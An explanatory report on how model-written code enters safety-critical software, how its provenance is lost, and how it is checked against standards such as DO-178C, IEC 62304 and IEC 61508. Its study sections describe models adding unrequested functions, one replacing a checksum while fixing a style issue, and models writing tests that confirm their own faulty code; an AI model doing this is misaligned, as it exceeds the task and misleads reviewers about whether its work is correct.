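# Tracing AI-Generated Code in Safety-Critical Software

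## What makes software safety-critical and how it is approved

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, times the beam in radiotherapy machines and shuts down reactors. Before putting it into service, a developer has to convince someone else, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that it is safe enough. The case for its safety consists mostly of records of what the software has to do, who checked it and how, and which version went into the product.

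Engineers now write part of this code with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and code that can generate new code on request. Model-written code is source code generated by such a model, even if a person later edited it. It can come from a coding assistant, which suggests code to a person who decides what to keep, or from a coding agent, which edits files, runs tests and submits changes with little human input. The main approval standards are older than both kinds of tool, and an auditor examining a finished product may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote.

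In an invented example, a coding agent drafts a 40-line C function that limits the speed of an actuator (a motor or hydraulic jack that moves a part such as a rudder). An engineer rewrites 10 of the lines, and a supplier ships the function inside a 200,000-line system.

Whether those 40 lines are safety-critical depends on what they control. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, defines a function as safety-critical if its failure when the airplane needs it would be catastrophic, meaning two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Flight control computers are the obvious example in avionics. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a company that builds such a computer and has to develop its software at the strictest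 level.

Medical software can be safety-critical even if a failure would harm only one patient. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, could release a strong beam with no target in place if the operator typed in the treatment quickly, and some of the resulting injuries were fatal (Medical Device HQ, *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*). For industrial control, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which does nothing until another system has a problem and then has to work. For defense, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) mentions the arming of nuclear warheads. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements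 than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against the system's own faults.

### Three standards

DO-178C is the standard for software in aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. It lists objectives, which are things an applicant has to show about the software, and the number that apply depends on the software's level, from A to E. Safety engineers set the level from the worst consequence of a failure. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft software, allows an applicant to propose another route to approval if it gives equivalent safety. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the level and make the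 evidence available on request.

The probability limits in this table come from the FAA, and the objective counts and coverage rules from Umer.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
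| Major: crew under significant strain, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor: slightly reduced safety margins | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No set amount |
| No safety effect | none | E | none | No set amount |

The invented rate limiter gets its level in this way, from the worst thing a runaway actuator could do to the aircraft, regardless of the code's length or author.

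IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers medical device software. IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) sets out processes for developing, maintaining and controlling such software, but leaves validation and final release of the device to other rules. Of the standard's three safety classes, MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* gives class A as software that can cause no injury and class B as software that can cause non-serious injury. Class C is for software that could cause death or serious injury. When manufacturers assign a class, they must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, so they cannot justify a lower class by arguing that a bug is unlikely. They can keep parts of the software in a lower class by separating them from the dangerous part. A second edition is in preparation, but the Johner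 Institute, a German firm that advises device makers, wrote in July 2026 that it might not appear until 2029.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and standards for particular industries build on it. It assigns each safety function, such as "close the valve when the pressure passes the limit", a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 to fewer than one in 100 million. For a function that acts only on rare demand, like the reactor shutdown, the chance of failure when called must be at most one in 10 at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. These numbers apply to the whole function, hardware included. For the software, the SIL determines which development and checking techniques the standard recommends, and how strongly.

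### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure comes from. Start with a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divide: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The result is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure once. (That implies roughly 3,300 hours a year for each aircraft, so 10⁸ hours in all, and 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1.)

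Now suppose that a team wants to show by testing alone that its software meets the limit. Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and it fails when the outside world happens to supply an input that triggers one. If that happens at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is no worse than 10⁻⁹, the team needs a failure-free run so long that software right at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

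e^(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 342,000 years.

Ten copies running side by side would cut the test time to 34,000 years, and Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, observe that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten. Even 10,000 copies would take 34 years, and a single failure during that time would spoil the result. Butler and Finelli's own figures use a limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Converted to a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they come to about 114,000 years for one copy, which is only the average wait for a first failure, with no statistical margin.

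Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They show that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, the chance of it surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for any length of time without failure therefore has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further billion is about one in a million.

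One way to try to get around this is to test, fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried that on published data from six programs and found that just exposing the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The returns diminish because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test data from a command and control system in which the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while the accumulated test time rose almost twelvefold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out by observation except to run the software for another long period.

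Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems, but the gain is small for a flight control program, which takes in ten or more inputs a second and needs each output checked. Having separate teams write several versions that vote on the output would work if the versions failed independently, but experiments found that they do not, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Mathematical proof can cover every input, so it does not rely on statistical evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and it can succeed even if that description is wrong.

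Statistical testing is still useful for lower reliability targets. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, the same formula gives about 300,000 hours, which 100 copies running in parallel can complete in about four months. At SIL 4, however, the guidance is inconsistent. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at that level, while another describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

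### Judging the process

Regulators therefore look at how a team developed the software as well as how the software behaves. Under FAA guidance, exhaustive tests and direct inspection may be enough for simple systems. For complex systems, where nobody can list all the possible states or there are too many tests to run, the applicant may use "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigor where a failure would do more harm.

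It is debatable how much confidence this deserves. DO-178C does not assign failure rates to its levels, and nobody has derived 10⁻⁹ from the 71 objectives of Level A. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the expected chance of failure is therefore one in twelve. This calculation assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones. I think model-written code matters most here, because a supplier that starts using a coding agent has changed its process, and it earned its good record with the old one. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council expert committee, recommends that developers state exactly what they claim about a system and support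 each claim with evidence.

The evidence is broadly similar under all three standards, whatever the documents are called:

- Plans, which the team writes before the work starts. A DO-178C applicant needs five of them, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.
- Requirements, at two depths in avionics. High-level requirements describe what the software does, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from. For the rate limiter, one of them would give the maximum speed of the actuator.
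- Traceability, meaning links that run from each requirement to the code and the tests for it, and back again. A reviewer who picks any line of the rate limiter should be able to find the requirement that explains it.
- Reviews of the requirements, the design and the code.
- Tests that the team derives from the requirements. For avionics at Levels A to C, measurements of how much of the code those tests exercised go with them.
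- Configuration records, which identify every item and version that went into a release and every approved change.
- Independence: someone other than the author carries out a check. The three standards differ most here. DO-178C requires it for many checks at Levels A and B, and under IEC 61508 the assessor must stand further from the project as the SIL rises, up to a separate organization at SIL 4. The clause headings of IEC 62304 include none on independence.

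### The developer and the tool

DO-178C has no objective on a developer's training or qualifications. It does separate roles, so the author of the code cannot also be its independent checker. IEC 61508 does require an organization to document that people with safety responsibilities are competent. Medical device makers handle competence through the quality management system that IEC 62304 assumes they have.

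None of the three standards requires a developer to state whether a person or a model drafted a given line, but they do require records of tools. A DO-178C applicant keeps an index of the development environment so that someone can rebuild and recheck the same software years later. A team that wants to skip checks on a tool's output must first qualify the tool, with evidence that it can be trusted. IEC 61508 comes closest to covering who or what wrote the code. When a tool generates items that go into the controlled set of project files, the record must include the tool's version and the items it produced. That rule was written with compilers and code generators in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a model's draft that an engineer then partly rewrites.

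One EASA rule could indirectly apply to a change of tool. A developer whose process was accepted under the older DO-178B may keep using that process for new software only if neither the process nor the development environment changes significantly. Adopting a coding agent looks like a significant change, although the rule dates from 2017 and was not written with such tools in mind.

### Three questions about provenance

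Provenance is the record of who or what wrote a piece of software, with which tool, and how the supplier built it. People often treat these as one question, but answering each takes different records.

A full account of who or what wrote the rate limiter attributes 30 lines to the agent and 10 to the engineer. Most teams would look for this information in the commits. A commit is a recorded change to a codebase in a version-control system such as Git. It includes the name of whoever submitted the change, who may have written all of it or none.

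An agent's name only partly identifies the tool that drafted a piece of code, because a vendor can put a new model behind the same product name. Someone who later learns that one model tends to make a certain mistake needs the model and its version to find the affected code.

The question of how the supplier built the product covers the commit the build started from, the compiler and its settings, and the outside components that went in. Suppliers often list those components in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of what a piece of software contains. An SBOM usually lists whole packages and libraries, so the 200,000-line system might appear as a few dozen entries, with the rate limiter inside one of them.

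## How model-written code reaches avionics, medical, industrial and defense software

The invented rate limiter could have got into its SBOM entry in several ways. An engineer may have accepted it a few lines at a time from editor suggestions, an agent may have written and committed it whole, or it may have arrived inside a library the supplier bought. The C code could be identical in all three cases, but the traces differ, so an auditor who knows which routes a supplier uses knows where to look for traces and where there will be none.

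### The routes and their traces

With code completion, the engineer presses a key to accept a suggested line or function in the editor. The accepted text then looks like anything the engineer typed, and the next commit carries the engineer's name. Pasting an answer from a chat window has the same result, though the chat may run on a different computer. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for AI use in public GitHub projects and studied agents because completion leaves no explicit trace there.

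Any evidence that an engineer used AI code completion is outside the codebase, in license invoices, the vendor's usage statistics for a company account, or network logs of the sites employees visited. These records can show that the engineer had a tool in the month a function appeared, but not which lines the tool generated. If the engineer used a personal account on a personal laptop, the employer has no records.

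A coding agent runs a model in a loop. The model asks to read a file, edit one or run the compiler, the surrounding program does so and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete. Many agents then commit the result themselves, and by default many sign it. Robbes and colleagues worked from a list of the traces that more than 50 agents leave:

- a trailer in the commit message that names the agent as co-author, or a line such as "Generated by" with the tool's name
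- less often, the agent's own name and email address as the author of the commit
- a branch name that starts with the agent's standard prefix
- a pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code) from the agent's own account
- instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tell an agent how to build and test the project, and configuration files for particular tools.

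Teams can turn off the signatures that agents add to commits. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, has a setting for this, and users of OpenAI's Codex can change the branch prefix. If an engineer lets the agent edit files but makes the commit by hand, the commit usually has no signature. The instruction files are more likely to remain because the agent needs them, but they show only that someone set up an agent in that repository, not what it wrote.

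A signature can also name a tool without identifying the model that wrote the code. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for engineers at AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier with a site in Regensburg, Germany. One model, inside an editor plugin called Cline, plans the work and passes the coding to other models on Amazon's cloud. The team compared several models for the coding, including Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that it had trained on AUMOVIO's own code. A trailer that named Cline would not show which model wrote a given function.

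Automatic fixes are an easily overlooked source of model-written code because they look like maintenance. Safety-critical C normally has to follow a coding standard, often MISRA C, which came out of the car industry. A static analyzer, which checks code without running it, can report a long list of violations in an old codebase, and teams are glad to automate the dull work of clearing them. Sonar, which published the *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, sells agents for this alongside its analyzers. One fixes issues on demand, and another revises pull requests until the automated checks pass.

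A commit shows an agent's name if the agent submits the fix from its own account, but only the engineer's name if an engineer accepts a suggested fix in the editor. The next analyzer report no longer lists the violation, so the team loses the record of it unless it keeps old reports.

Fixes also make a function's age a poor guide to who wrote it. Under the simple pattern checkers that Zinovyeva and colleagues built, AUMOVIO's human-written C code broke an average of 2.45 coding rules per function, compared with 1.22 for the best model's code. This is partly because engineers often leave out a check for an invalid pointer when they know that the calling function has already made it. A model-based tool that clears such warnings will add checks to functions written long before such models existed, so a function from 2015 could contain a few model-written lines.

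Models also write tests, requirements and documents. In *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four embedded software companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. One company uses models to generate test cases "a lot", and another has custom agents for unit tests. Some participants described agents that produce compliance documents.

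Generated tests are usually stored in the repository, so they leave the same traces as other code. Requirements are often stored elsewhere. At AUMOVIO, a comment above each function cites the requirement by number, and the requirement's text is in a separate database. If an engineer pastes in a requirement that a chatbot wrote, the database will normally attribute the edit to that engineer. A model's mistake in a requirement can end up in code that a person writes. If a model drafted the rate limiter's requirement and got the maximum speed wrong, an engineer could implement the requirement correctly by hand and still ship the wrong limit.

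Purchased components and open-source libraries bring in code written by other developers' AI tools. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Adoption was higher among newer projects, but otherwise large and mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small ones. These are public projects of every kind, very few of them safety-critical, and the estimate cannot include code completion or agents set to leave no traces. Still, a supplier that uses a few dozen open-source packages should expect some of them to contain agent-written code.

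Anyone who reads the project's history can see the trailers. But a supplier typically copies in a release archive, which contains the files without the history. The history in the supplier's own repository then begins with one commit, such as "import version 3.2", under the name of whoever did the import. A commercial component may arrive as a compiled library and a manual, in which case the default trace is a name and a version number, plus whatever the contract requires the seller to disclose.

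Finally, models can write the scripts that build the product and the harnesses that run its tests. One of the companies Sun and Staron studied is moving toward teams of agents that work in its build and test pipeline "like the teams today". People may scrutinize this code less because it never ships, even though a build script selects the source files and compiler settings, and a harness determines whether a test has passed. Scripts in the repository leave the same traces as other commits. If someone pasted a model's answer into the settings page of a build server, the only trace may be the server's own change log, if it has one.

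### The rate limiter from draft to delivery

In the invented example, an engineer at the supplier opens a coding agent in the project's repository, which contains a CLAUDE.md file, and gives it the low-level requirement for the actuator's maximum speed. The agent reads the neighboring files, writes the 40 lines, compiles them, corrects a type error, runs the unit tests and commits the function to a new branch. Git lists the engineer as the author because the agent runs under the engineer's identity, and a trailer names the agent as co-author, so the record is accurate at this point.

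The engineer reads the draft and dislikes how it handles the first cycle after power-up, when there is no earlier position to compare with. The engineer rewrites those 10 lines by hand and commits them without a trailer, since no agent took part. Anyone who compares the two commits can see that the agent wrote 30 of the lines and the engineer wrote 10.

A reviewer approves the branch, and the engineer merges it with the "squash" option, which combines all the commits on a branch into one. Many teams like this because it leaves one commit per change in the history. Whether the trailer survives depends on the hosting service's settings and on how the engineer edits the combined message. If it survives, it covers all 40 lines, including the 10 that the engineer wrote. If not, all 40 appear to be human-written. Either way, the main branch no longer shows which lines the model wrote, and this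 will be hard to recover once someone deletes the old branch and Git clears out its commits.

Some months later the supplier delivers the 200,000-line system to an aircraft manufacturer, either as a source archive without the Git history or as a compiled program, along with test results, traceability tables and an SBOM. The rate limiter makes up 0.02% of the lines. The manufacturer's engineers can trace it to its requirement and its tests, as DO-178C intends, but the delivery contains no record of the agent. That information was lost through routine steps, and nobody tried to hide it.

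### Evidence on adoption

Two surveys have asked embedded developers about AI-generated code. The sponsors of both sell security products and benefit if customers believe that such code is widespread and needs monitoring.

RunSafe Security (2025), which sells software that hardens embedded devices against attack, surveyed more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Of these, 80.5% use AI tools in embedded development, and 83.5% have deployed AI-generated code to production. According to the release, such code runs in medical devices, industrial control systems, cars and energy infrastructure, among other places.

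The wording behind the headline figures is broad. According to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, the first figure covers help with tasks such as coding, testing or documentation, and the second covers production use "either broadly or in limited cases". A team that shipped one generated configuration script could answer yes to both. Nearly half of the respondents reported AI-generated code in multiple systems.

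More respondents have shipped AI-generated code than use AI tools, which is odd. If the sample was exactly 200, which is consistent with the half-percent figures, then 161 use the tools and 167 have shipped the code, so at least six have shipped it without currently using the tools. They may have stopped using the tools, received the code from a supplier, or answered one question for themselves and the other for their company.

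The summaries also differ on how many people avoid AI. Help Net Security reports that nobody does and that the remaining 20% or so are evaluating it, while Landon (2025), in *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development, and Organizations Must Evolve Security Practices*, gives 2% with no AI usage, which is four people in a sample of 200. These figures most likely come from different questions. Help Net Security also describes a question about depth of use, to which a small fraction answered "none", and someone still evaluating tools could reasonably choose that answer.

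Testing was the most common use of AI at 28%, with code generation at 19%, which also appears to conflict with the 83.5% who have shipped generated code. The figures would be consistent if each person named only their main use. AI would then reach these teams more often through their tests than through the product itself.

Black Duck (2025), which sells tools that look for security flaws and license problems in software, commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 785 development and security professionals in June 2025. It reports that 89.3% of organizations use AI coding assistants, but this is the share of respondents who said their organization uses them, and a large company could count even if only one team did. Black Duck also found Python overtaking C++ in some contexts. Python is unlikely to be used in flight control computers, so the sample probably includes a good deal of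 uncertified software.

For an auditor, the most useful result of Black Duck's survey is that developers often use AI assistants at companies that prohibit them. A Black Duck article reports that 25% of organizations prohibit the tools and that 75% of those admit developers use them anyway. Corey Hamilton, the survey's lead researcher, puts that share at about 70%. Black Duck's release reports that developers use AI against policy at 18% of all companies, which is 72% of the quarter that prohibit it, so the three estimates of the share agree to within rounding.

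If a quarter of organizations prohibit coding assistants, at most 75% can be using them with permission, so the 89.3% that use them must include some that forbid them. Subtracting the 18% where assistants are used despite a ban leaves about 71% with permission. Roughly one in five of the organizations that use assistants is therefore breaking its own rules. The true share may be higher, since Black Duck describes the 18% as organizations that "are aware of" such use, which excludes use that developers hide. A supplier's written ban on AI tools is thus weak evidence that its code contains no model output.

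Black Duck found that 54.4% of companies scan pasted code snippets for license obligations. These scans do little to catch model-written code because they generally match text against known open-source code, and a newly generated function may match nothing.

Neither set of published results shows how much code was generated or where in the product it is used. A respondent whose team generated one diagnostic script counts the same as one whose team generated half of a controller, and the published figures do not separate software by assurance level. Sonar reports that AI writes 65% of committed code among developers in general, but applying that figure to embedded software would be a guess.

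The only source that describes regulated firms' plans, Qt's *AI for Embedded Systems*, also comes from a vendor, which sells tools for building device interfaces. It describes medical device makers that ruled out AI a year earlier and now set targets for the share of committed code that AI must generate. It also mentions defense contractors that are evaluating models to run in their own data centers. The US military has been buying coding tools for its own developers. Qt names none of the firms and expects realistic adoption in regulated industries to take two to five years. That timeline is hard to reconcile with the 83.5% of teams in RunSafe's survey that have already shipped model-written code, unless much of what the respondents call production is software whose failure would hurt nobody.

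None of these sources names a certified product whose maker has publicly declared model-written code in it. The closest named case is AUMOVIO, where nine engineers used the assistant for two weeks on their own tasks in active production projects. Four used it daily and four rarely. Zinovyeva and colleagues, who built the assistant, collected no usage data from it and have no record of whether anyone committed the generated code or how heavily they edited it first, so they cannot say whether any of its output is now in a car. The lack of a public declaration elsewhere proves little, since none of the three standards requires one and a maker has no obvious commercial reason to volunteer it.

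### A first inventory

An inventory records which tools could have written code for a product, in which repositories, through which suppliers and since when. It need not identify individual lines, and a small team can draft one for a single product before anyone decides whether to search more closely.

1. List everything that goes into the delivered software or helps to produce it, including test code, build scripts, the requirements database and bought components. The configuration records and the SBOM are a better starting point than people's memory.

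2. List the tools. Purchase records and company accounts show the official ones, and a list of installed editor plugins will usually turn up more. Check whether the static analyzer has gained a model-based fix feature, and in which version. Note the underlying model wherever the vendor states it.

3. Ask the engineers, and promise that nobody will get into trouble for the answer. Given Black Duck's figures, a question about approved tools will miss a lot. It is better to ask whether they have ever pasted a model's answer into this project, roughly when, and for what.

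4. Search the full history of each repository, including branches that never merged. The command `git log --all -i --grep='co-authored-by'` finds the trailers whatever their capitalization, which varies between agents, but it also finds human co-authors, so someone has to go through the results. The command `git log --all --diff-filter=A -- '*AGENTS.md' '*CLAUDE.md'` shows when instruction files first appeared, even if someone later deleted them. Look for settings that turn signatures off as well, because a lack of trailers means nothing while such a setting is active.

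5. Write to each supplier. Ask which AI tools its developers use, since which release, and whether for product code, tests or documents. Ask too whether it has put the same questions to its own suppliers, and whether it keeps the full repository history. RunSafe's own recommendations, as Landon reports them, include vendor assessments of this kind. "We don't know" is a useful answer if the inventory records it as such, and a blank is not.

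6. Give each item a date of first use, taken from the earliest evidence of any kind: a trailer, an invoice or an engineer's recollection. If there is no evidence, enter "unknown". A practical lower bound is June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of its Copilot assistant. Few developers had a tool that could write whole functions before then, so lines that nobody has changed since are very unlikely to be model-written. The bound applies to the last change to each line and not to the age of the file, because of the automatic fixes.

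For the invented supplier, part of the result might look like this:

| Item | Tools | Earliest evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control repository | Coding agent | CLAUDE.md file, May 2025 | Which functions it wrote |
| Build server scripts | None on record | None | Who edits them, and how |
| Bought motor driver library | Seller allows coding assistants | Seller's letter: since version 4.1, January 2024 | Whether any output is in the version in use |
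| Requirements database | Chat assistant | Engineer's recollection, fall 2024 | Which requirements it drafted |

The squash merge may have removed the rate limiter's trailer, but its repository is still on the list because of the instruction file. Sun and Staron's interviews suggest that an inventory will rarely show more than this about how a model produced a particular function. An engineer at one of the companies wanted to store the prompts and an identifier for each model, but said that "there's no process for that yet".

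## Checking model-written code against safety requirements

Once a supplier knows where model-written code may be, someone has to decide whether it is good enough to keep. Most published experiments measure either whether the code follows a coding standard or whether it works as intended, and code can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### Rule compliance and working code

MISRA C and MISRA C++ ban constructs that are easy to get wrong, such as silent conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) gave five chatbots the same request for C++ code that computes popular checksums (numbers that let a receiver detect damaged data) and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyzer, found violations in all five answers, which were 52 to 69 lines long.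 DeepSeek-V3 had 13 violations, GPT-4o 18, Microsoft Copilot 25, Gemini 2.0 Flash 32 and Meta AI 67. The paper came out in June 2025 and newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are out of date.

DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations but was the only code that did not compile. Sixteen of GPT-4o's 18 violations come from two lines of test code. When Umer pointed out a single violation to DeepSeek, it fixed that one and left two others in the same function. Gemini received only the main function to correct, but its answer also included new versions of the checksum functions, one with a comment describing it as non-standard. An engineer who pasted in the whole answer would have fixed a style violation but also replaced the checksum.

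In December 2025, Öztop (2026) ran a similar test against MISRA C:2012, described in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a technical report for a master's program at Middle East Technical University. The six tools were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot and a Claude model listed in the report as "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", probably a slip for Sonnet 4.5. Each tool wrote two functions, a CRC16 checksum and a COBS encoder, three times each. COBS encoding rewrites a packet so that it contains no zero bytes, which allows a zero to mark the packet's end. It involves much more work with pointers and buffers than CRC16 does.

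On CRC16 the tools averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations per file, and only GitHub Copilot needed help to produce working code. COBS separated them:

| Tool | Average violations | Runs that worked | Wrote an unrequested decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a compile fix | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 | No |
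| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.4 | 2 of 3 | Yes |

Öztop calls this a "compliance paradox" and suggests that Claude sacrificed the logic to follow the coding rules. Three runs per tool are too few to show that. If Claude and GPT-5.2 were equally reliable and four of their six runs worked, GPT-5.2 would come out this far ahead by chance one time in five. Gemini also did well on both measures, so a tool can follow the rules and still produce working code. It is safer to conclude that a low violation count is weak evidence that the code works.

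The violations differ in seriousness too. Of the 132 in the COBS files, 68 break one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit. The three most dangerous are cases of pointer arithmetic that could reach an invalid address, all in the decoders that nobody had asked for. An avionics team would have to justify unrequested code with a derived requirement or delete it.

*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) uses a loop that checks each draft and has the model try again after a failure. The task was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, is small enough to run on a workstation, so confidential data does not have to be sent outside. Each draft had to contain the right function, compile, pass the analyzer cppcheck (including MISRA rules) and pass unit tests. The model was not given the details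 of failed tests, so it could not tailor its code to them. Over three runs it needed 16.3 attempts on average, with cppcheck accounting for 4.3 and the unit tests for eight.

All three finished versions then drove a car in the CARLA simulator, where they stayed about 10 meters behind a lead vehicle with randomized behavior and braked within the limit of 5 m/s². The team chose the 10-meter target itself. It also adopted the minimum distance in the ISO standard for cruise control, and that minimum grows with speed. The two requirements are hard to reconcile at higher speeds, since 10 meters is a one-second gap at 36 km/h but a third of a second at 108 km/h. A function that held 10 meters on a highway would pass any test of the team's target while violating the ISO minimum.

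In October 2026 Zinovyeva and colleagues reported on engineers and agents at AUMOVIO. Generated C scored better than human C on their pattern checkers, largely because of its redundant pointer checks. In C++, where more of the rules concern the company's own architecture, human code scored better. It broke 0.84 coding rules per function, compared with 1.25 for the best model, the team's trained version of Qwen3-32B, and 2.61 for Claude Sonnet 4. The team scored 822 functions but reported no compilation or test results, so the figures do not show whether the code works. The redundant checks are also a drawback in a small controller, because every extra branch takes up memory and complicates the analysis of worst-case timing. Only one of the nine engineers in the pilot said that the output always followed the rules.

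*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) compares thirteen models, including the strongest of October 2026. Models that solved more programming problems on the first try also left fewer security issues per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.97. But on SusVibes, a benchmark with both functional and security tests, every frontier model in the comparison passed the functional tests on 38 to 44 percentage points more tasks than the security tests. Functional safety differs from security against attackers, but both depend on how code handles inputs that ordinary tests leave out.

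### Correlated error

Code and its tests have correlated error when both tend to be wrong in the same way. Suppose the low-level requirement for the invented rate limiter reads "move the actuator by at most 0.5 degrees per cycle". The requirements document defines a cycle as 20 milliseconds, so the maximum speed is 25 degrees per second, but the scheduler calls the function every 10 milliseconds. A model that takes "cycle" to mean "call" writes a function that allows 0.5 degrees per call, so the actuator can move at 50 degrees per second.

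The engineer then asks the same model for a unit test. The test requests a 10-degree move, calls the function once and checks for a movement of 0.5 degrees. It passes. The code also compiles, follows the MISRA rules and could reach full test coverage, because every line does what it was written to do.

As a rough calculation, suppose any reader has a 5% chance of misreading this requirement. If an independent tester writes the test, a misreading gets through only when both the code and the test contain it, which happens at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 requirements. If the test is based on the same reading as the code, a misreading gets through 5% of the time, or once in 20.

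In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python functions from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the same models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as its faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone. Showing the model both the code and the description was little better than showing it the code alone, which suggests that the model worked mainly from the code. Asking it to reason step by step did not help.

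Neither line coverage nor the number of tests would have revealed the problem. In nearly all conditions, the tests executed about 95% or more of the lines. One prompting method led Claude Haiku to write almost twice as many tests as it wrote from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example in which a faulty comparison always returned false because it compared two different types of text object. The model treated this as the intended behavior and wrote a test asserting it.

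It is easy to accidentally let code influence tests that are supposed to be independent of it. An engineer writing for AdaCore, which sells compilers and proof tools for critical software, asked an agent to write requirements for an existing C++ service and then tests from those requirements. The engineer had not forbidden the agent to read the C++, and it did, so the code influenced the tests.

### Human tests, second models and static analysis

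Each remedy compares the code with something different, and that determines whether it would catch the invented mistake.

| Remedy | Compares the code with | Catches the doubled speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by a person who has not seen the code | That person's reading of the requirement | Yes, if the person looks up "cycle" |
| Tests by a second model that has not seen the code | The second model's reading | Perhaps, unless it misreads "cycle" too |
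| Static analysis | General rules of the language | No |
| Formal proof | A written specification | Only if the specification includes the timing |
| Test on the real actuator | Measured speed | Yes |

Human tests work best when testers write them from the requirement, before or without reading the code, as the independence rules in avionics intend. An older test suite is less reliable. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human commits in open-source projects with model-written versions and reran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's versions passed most often, 124 times. A manual review of all 212 commits found that some of the code that passed was still wrong.

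Checking code with a second model costs little, but the benefit is uncertain. Konstantinou and colleagues always used the same model for code and tests, so their result shows the value of a fresh session, not of a different model. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family can miss the same defect. Even models from different companies train on much of the same public code, so they may misread some requirements in the same way, much as programs written by separate human teams tend to fail on the same inputs.

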